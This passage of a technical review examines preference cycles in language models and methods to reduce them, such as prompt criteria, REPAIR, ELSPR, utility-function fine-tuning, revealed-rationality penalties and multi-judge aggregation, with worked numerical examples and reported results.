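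The four-step prompt also let the model choose its own utility function, as long as each extra dollar mattered less than the last. Suppose a gamble leaves someone with either $100 or $1,000, with equal chances. It is worth a guaranteed $433 or so if utility is the square root of wealth, but only about $316 if utility is the logarithm. A model that used the square root in one session and the logarithm in another would prefer the gamble to a guaranteed $400 in the first session and the $400 in the second. Its choices could still form a cycle, even though it followed the procedure each time.

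Another prompt summarised psychological findings about how people depart from expected utility and told the models to avoid those mistakes. The share of rational answers was 29 points lower than with the single sentence. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another possible explanation is that the models imitated the mistakes described in the prompt, as with the invented currencies in *Mimicry without understanding*. If so, warning a model about the cycles in Tversky's experiment might produce more of them.

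PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* comes closest to counting preference cycles again after adding a criterion to the prompt. It is documentation for a software package and has not been peer reviewed. GPT-4o-mini chose actions in five office tasks, such as handling a support ticket. Each task had five possible actions, and the model chose one from each of the ten possible pairs and from each of five sets of three. A case passed if the 15 choices contained no contradiction.

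On average across the five tasks, 80% of cases passed with a bare instruction and 84% passed with if-then rules. The rules raised the pass rate by 20 and 30 points in two tasks and lowered it by 10 points in the other three. PrefGraph reports only rates that are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten cases per figure, so each 10-point drop could be a single case. If-then rules may also name the best action without ranking the rest, which gives the model little guidance when that action is missing from the menu.

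### Showing a model its own cycles

The rule of transitivity is hard to apply to one pair at a time. If a model picks A over B in one session and B over C in another, it can't use those choices in a third session to infer that it should pick A over C.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) avoided this in its card-game experiment by showing models the cycles themselves. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 compared cards from Dominion, a deck-building game, using 50 random sets of six cards. The experimenters then asked about each cycle in three wordings, each with one version about keeping the cycle and one about removing it.

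GPT-4 had fewer cycles and, when asked, chose to remove them every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep them. But the experimenters describe no second round of card choices, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could remove a cycle. Reversing any one of the three preferences would break a cycle among three cards, and the models weren't asked which one they would reverse.

The experimenters argue that incompetence can't explain the cycles, because both models nearly always chose correctly when one card was strictly better than the other. This is weak evidence about closer pairs, where a model may still lack enough knowledge of the game. Some cycles may also come from position bias, since the models seem to have compared each pair in both orders, and both answers went into the same graph.

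The experimenters worried that a model that would revise its unstable preferences might also revise the ones that keep it safe. So they treated GPT-4's tendency to remove cycles from its preferences as a possible warning sign rather than a goal.

### Earlier answers

The rule becomes much more useful if the model can also see its earlier answers. Whenever those answers imply a preference between two options, the model can follow it. If no chain of earlier choices connects the two options, neither answer can complete a cycle. A model that always followed the implied preferences would therefore never have intransitive preferences.

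The resulting ranking could still be arbitrary, because it can depend on the order of the questions. In the example of the three flats, a model might pick the flat that is better on more attributes unless its earlier answers imply otherwise. If the first two questions are A against B and B against C, it picks A and then B, so it must then pick A over C, and A comes first. If they are B against C and C against A, B comes first. If they are C against A and A against B, C comes first.

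*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models can use a list of preferences when it settles the question. In one test, two models correctly answered every comparison that the list settled, but when it didn't settle which of two bundles was better, they almost never said that they couldn't decide. In another task with no determinate answer, some replies assumed that the question contained a typo, while others acknowledged that no chain of preferences connected the options and chose anyway. Such guesses can't create a cycle if the model's later choices are consistent with them, but a later reader of the list could mistake them for real preferences.

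These results contrast with the gamble experiment, in which a record of ten recent choices made all 12 models less consistent. Those models were not told to be consistent and had to answer without reasoning. They also saw a history of choices instead of an explicit list of preferences to follow. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

### Which causes information can reach

Adding information to the prompt is most likely to remove preference cycles caused by missing information or an ambiguous question. For example, in the document searches that *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* describes, the prompt could specify which kind of relevance counts.

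Listing every option in every prompt might help too. DRMacIver (2018) argues that even someone who maximises expected utility will have intransitive preferences if they don't know all the options in advance and can't inspect parts of their own reasoning. The argument is informal, and DRMacIver had not checked all the details.

Cycles that come from switching between rankings are harder to remove by adding knowledge. Chawla and colleagues found inconsistency even when the wording and presentation order stayed the same, including in dilemmas where the prompt already describes the people on the road. More facts about those people might not help. An instruction to protect the youngest might keep the model to one ranking, but only to the extent that the model follows it.

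Adding facts about the options doesn't remove position bias, although a large enough difference between the options can outweigh the bias. Facts also can't produce a preference between options that are equal in every way that matters. A tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, would prevent cycles among these options but reveal nothing about what the model prefers.

Ranking options that are good in different ways requires deciding how much weight to give each quality. A judge can assess each requirement separately, as in *Back to Blackwell* (2026), but the ranking still depends on the weights, as it did for the three flats, which had separate scores from the start.

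## Repairs to the training and to the collected answers

Researchers have also tried to remove preference cycles without relying on the prompt. Some change the training examples, some change the training goal, and others leave the model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. The training repairs tested so far use fine-tuning, a comparatively short round of extra training for an already trained model.

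### Turning noisy comparisons into a ranking

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces REPAIR, a method that replaces contradictory training comparisons with consistent ones. It scores each item by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by the number of comparisons it took part in. It then ranks the items by score and uses the ranking to generate a new set of comparisons.

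Suppose the original judgements are A over B, B over C, C over A and A over D. A has two wins and one loss, for a score of 1/3. B and C each have one win and one loss, for a score of 0, and D scores −1. In the new data, A therefore beats C, which reverses the original judgement. The comparison of B with C disappears because their scores are equal. B and C each gain a win over D, although neither was originally compared with D.

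Liu and colleagues tested REPAIR on people's comparisons of text summaries. These contained few cycles, so the team added noise by reversing a random 10% of the comparisons. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the noisy comparisons and, separately, on the repaired ones.

| Llama 3 8B | Sets of five without a cycle | Same choice in both orders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
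| Fine-tuned on noisy data | 91.9% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuned on repaired data | 95.4% | 91.2% | 70.1% |

A set of five items contains ten triads, and a set with any cycle has between one and five cyclic triads. The share of sets with a cycle fell from 18.9% to 4.6%, so the share of cyclic triads went from between 1.9% and 9.5% to between 0.5% and 2.3%.

About three quarters of the improvement in transitivity came from fine-tuning on the noisy data, before any repair. REPAIR also doubled the number of comparisons, but it still improved transitivity when Liu and colleagues used equal amounts of data. The share of sets without a cycle rose from 92.4% to 96.3%, while agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%.

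The untuned model scored 81.1% in one round of testing and 84.7% in another, so a gain of 3.5 points in a single round could be noise. However, models fine-tuned on repaired data scored higher than those fine-tuned on noisy data every time, including in an experiment on ranking search results (91.3% against 86.7%). In that experiment, Liu and colleagues also used each model to guide a sorting program that saves time by assuming transitivity and skipping comparisons. The correlation between the program's ranking and the reference ranking was 0.19 with the untuned model, 0.58 after fine-tuning on noisy data and 0.61 after fine-tuning on repaired data.

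In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues do not report results for a model fine-tuned on the original summaries data, without the added noise. Their results therefore show that REPAIR can undo random errors, but not that it improves on ordinary human judgements. Random errors tend to cancel out across many comparisons, but if people had disagreed because they valued different qualities in a summary, the ranking would have been a compromise between their views rather than a correction of errors.

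### Filtering a judge's training data

Developers often train a small judge on a larger judge's verdicts, and the small judge may learn the larger one's contradictions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to prevent this by filtering the verdicts first. The larger judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, compared 14 models' answers to each AlpacaEval question two at a time, in both orders. For each question, the researchers drew a graph with an arrow from each losing answer to the answer that beat it. If swapping the order changed the verdict, they counted a tie and drew arrows both ways.

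They then looked for groups of three or more answers in which one can follow the arrows from any answer to any other, leaving out groups where all the answers tie. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both answers. They kept only the original verdicts that agreed with this ranking, about 80% of them.

The test used answers from seven other models. The table shows the share of answers that belong to a contradictory group, averaged over five collections of questions.

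| Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuned on all verdicts | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| Fine-tuned on filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 48.1% |

Both small judges became more consistent than their teacher model, Qwen2.5-Max, which scored 68.0%. Removing a random 20% of the verdicts had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the improvement depends on which verdicts the filter removes. Agreement with people rose only slightly for the Qwen judge, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

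These percentages aren't directly comparable to the lower cycle rates in other experiments, because they measure something different. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it ties the best with the worst. A path of arrows then leads from every answer to every other, so all seven count as contradictory, even though there is no strict preference cycle. If the judge decided every pair by a coin flip and gave the same verdict in both orders, about 96% of the answers would be in such groups. A judge that always picked whichever answer came first would score 0%, because every pair would be a tie.

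The filter also removes some position bias. When swapping the order of a pair reverses the verdict, at most one of the two verdicts can agree with the final ranking, so the filter discards at least one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more consistent verdicts on single pairs, with no change in how the judge relates one pair to another.

The benefit was much smaller when the judge could declare ties. On the collection of questions that supplied the training data, filtering lowered the Qwen judge's average by 13 points without ties and by 3 points with them. On one of the five collections, the filtered version did worse. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces intransitivity without eliminating it.

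### Training towards a chosen utility function

Instead of cleaning the examples, a developer can choose a utility function and train the model to follow it. Buchanan and Foster did this with choices between investment portfolios, after testing 12 models for several kinds of inconsistency.

Cycles were rare from the start. For each triad in which a model chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters checked whether it also chose A over C. Random choices would pass this test half the time. The 12 models passed it between 85.7% and 100% of the time, and four never failed.

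Other inconsistencies were much worse. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one position. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two also changed the odds of a model choosing one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster score this effect on a scale where 1 means no change. Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

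For the training, they defined the value of a portfolio as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β is the aversion to risk. Take a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 40%. With β at 0.0045, their values are about 7.3 and 4.2, so the model should prefer the safer one. With β at 0.0001, they are about 8.0 and 11.8, so it should prefer the riskier one.

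Fine-tuning then adjusted Llama 3.1 8B to bring the gap between the two answers' logits in line with the difference in value times a constant that sets how decisive the model is. If the match were perfect, cycles would be impossible, as they are whenever preferences follow a fixed set of scores.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical options | Odds unchanged by a worse third option |
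|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Trained to be nearly risk-neutral | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| Trained to be risk-averse | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

On portfolios that were not in the training data, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, very close to the targets. The effect on cycles is unclear because there were almost none to remove. The untuned model's score probably reflects a single cycle among fewer than 200 triads, and the risk-averse model's score could be one cycle among as few as 24. Even a small error in matching the target β can reverse a choice between portfolios of nearly equal value.

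The clearer gain is that position bias almost disappeared. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning can replace a model's preferences with ones that someone has written down. This is harder for jokes or moral dilemmas, where nobody has a formula for the right answer. Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models only on portfolios.

### A penalty for choices that no utility function explains

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a training penalty that doesn't require anyone to choose the utility function. It uses representation theorems, under which behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective can explain it. A developer could generate artificial choices, measure how far the model's answers break the axioms, and penalise the model by that amount.

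Suppose a model has $12 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and bananas $2, it buys two apples and five bananas. When the prices are swapped, it buys five apples and two bananas. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $9 and kept $3. If the model always prefers more fruit to less, its choices imply that it strictly prefers each basket to the other. The same test can find longer cycles of preferences.

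The penalty measures how much smaller the budgets would have to be for the contradiction to disappear. Here it is 25%, because the model could not have afforded the other basket with less than $9. Andrews proves that if prices vary at random and the model always spends its whole budget, the penalty is zero exactly when some utility function explains every choice. The penalty also changes smoothly as the model changes its purchases, so training can reward small improvements that a count of cycles would miss.

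Andrews describes a similar penalty for probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, someone can bet equal amounts against both and profit whatever the weather. Another penalty depends on whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a model's investments.

For pairwise choices, a developer could instead penalise violations of the triangle inequality. This would not penalise any cycle mild enough to come from a mixture of orderings.

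The proposal includes no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether such a penalty would carry over to choices outside the training data. Models may also have little room to improve on simple versions of the test. Andrews cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on this measure of budget choices, and suggests that problems with more goods would be harder.

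Andrews also warns that coherent preferences can still be bad. If the list of goods stays the same, a model that spends its whole budget on the first one has a penalty of zero, because a utility function that values only that good explains all its choices. A model with harmful aims could also have a penalty of zero. The penalty therefore has to accompany another training signal that guides which preferences the model learns.

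### Correcting the answers instead of the model

Developers can also collect a judge's verdicts first and remove the cycles afterwards. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the verdicts of several judges into one graph and then remove its cycles. They report that small judges combined this way, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, outperformed the much larger Qwen2 72B.

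Combining judges isn't enough by itself to remove cycles. Suppose three judges rank three answers A-B-C, two rank them B-C-A and two rank them C-A-B. Every judge is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. One way to remove this cycle is to delete the closest verdict, C over A, which leaves the ranking A-B-C.

The procedure continues until no cycle remains, so its result would have no cycles even if the judges had chosen at random. The absence of cycles therefore doesn't measure the judges' quality. The procedure also doesn't change the judges. If all seven compare the same answers again, the majority will form the same cycle, and a money pump can still exploit an agent that acts on each new verdict without the cleaning step. A round-robin tournament scored with a Bradley–Terry model has the same limitation.

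Hu and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true preference structure under certain assumptions. This guarantee is useful when a true ranking exists and the judges report it with some error, but less useful when there is no true ranking. In the example with seven judges, four prefer C to A, and a procedure that deletes their verdict settles a disagreement without correcting any mistake.

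Hu and colleagues also use the cleaned comparisons to select fine-tuning data, so the correction affects a model's weights, much as in REPAIR and ELSPR.

### Training on preferences that keep their cycles

Some methods accept cycles instead of removing them. Where a standard reward model gives each answer one score, the General Preference Model gives it several numbers, which lets it represent cycles. In the simplest case, A has the numbers (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and

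log-odds(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If every option's second number is 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), it gives log-odds of 0.87 for A over B, B over C, and C over A, so each option beats the next about 70% of the time.

A developer who trains a model on such preferences has no best answer to aim for, because every answer loses to another. One alternative is to aim for a mixture of answers. In this example, a model that always gives A loses to C 70% of the time. A model that gives A, B and C equally often wins half its comparisons against each of them, and no other mixture has a higher worst-case win rate. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) also works with cyclic preferences in training.

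This approach suits a chatbot whose users disagree about what makes a good reply, since variety does little harm there. It is less suitable for an agent that buys or trades, because even an accurately represented cycle can be unsafe to act on.

### Do persistent cycles show that training is at fault?

Cycles that survive changes to the prompt may seem to prove that the fault lies in training. This argument assumes that reasoning and added knowledge leave cycles in place, that they would have removed any cycles caused by the prompt, and that the only other possible cause is what the model learned in training. Some would also conclude that any fix applied after the main training must fail.

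Good evidence supports the first premise when the reasoning comes from a prompt. Liu and colleagues compared direct answers with written reasoning for ten models on judging summaries, ranking documents and putting events in order. Reasoning lowered the share of five-item sets without a cycle in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and left it unchanged in the other. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 91% to 65% on summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model applies different standards in different comparisons when it writes out its reasoning. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and reasoning learned in training made the newer GPT-5.4 models more consistent. No one has measured how added facts affect cycles.

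The second premise is weaker because a few failed prompts don't show that every prompt would fail. For example, having the model score each option separately rules out cycles without any training.

The third premise is in one sense true but uninformative, since all of a model's dispositions come from its training, including its position bias and its knowledge of city populations. A more informative claim is that contradictory examples taught the model contradictory preferences. The ELSPR results give this some support, since judges trained on filtered verdicts were more consistent than judges trained on all of them. But in both the ELSPR and the REPAIR experiments, even fine-tuning on contradictory data made models more consistent than before, so contradictions in that data can't have caused the cycles the models already had. Those cycles might come from contradictions in earlier training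 data, or from little practice at the task.

Fine-tuning is a post-hoc fix, and it reduced intransitivity in both experiments, so it also doesn't follow that post-hoc fixes must fail. Whether a particular fix is worth using depends on what causes the cycles, and there are at least four explanations besides contradictory training data.

Yu and colleagues compare a judge facing near-ties to someone looking at a series of colours from yellow to orange who can't tell neighbouring shades apart. Pooling many answers is usually enough in these cases, because ranking nearly equal options in the wrong order does little harm. Training a model to choose firmly between such options could teach it distinctions that don't exist. A strict measure can also count harmless patterns of ties as faults. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Max declare ties, its share of answers in contradictory groups rose from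 68.0% to 76.6%.

**Position bias** is a fault in the model, but it can often be corrected in the collected answers. When Buchanan and Foster offered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 two identical portfolios, all three chose almost entirely by position. Yet none produced a cycle once the experimenters had combined the answers from both orders. Combining orders can still create cycles if the bias varies from pair to pair, and fine-tuning is then the better remedy.

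If a model switches between rankings, collecting more answers won't remove the intransitivity. Fine-tuning could hold the model to one ranking more firmly than putting a criterion in the prompt would, but it would also suppress the other points of view. A developer may want to keep those if the model serves people who disagree.

**Questions with no settled answer.** When options are good in different ways, any method that ranks them has to decide how much each quality counts, usually without anyone noticing. REPAIR decides by counting wins and losses, and Buchanan and Foster's utility function decides through the value of β. ELSPR avoids the decision in the simplest case, a three-way cycle. Each answer has one win, so the filter treats them as tied and discards all the verdicts. The small judge therefore learns nothing about such cases and will still pick a winner when given one. A developer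 who wants it to report that there is no clear winner would have to keep those cases in the training data and label them as ties.
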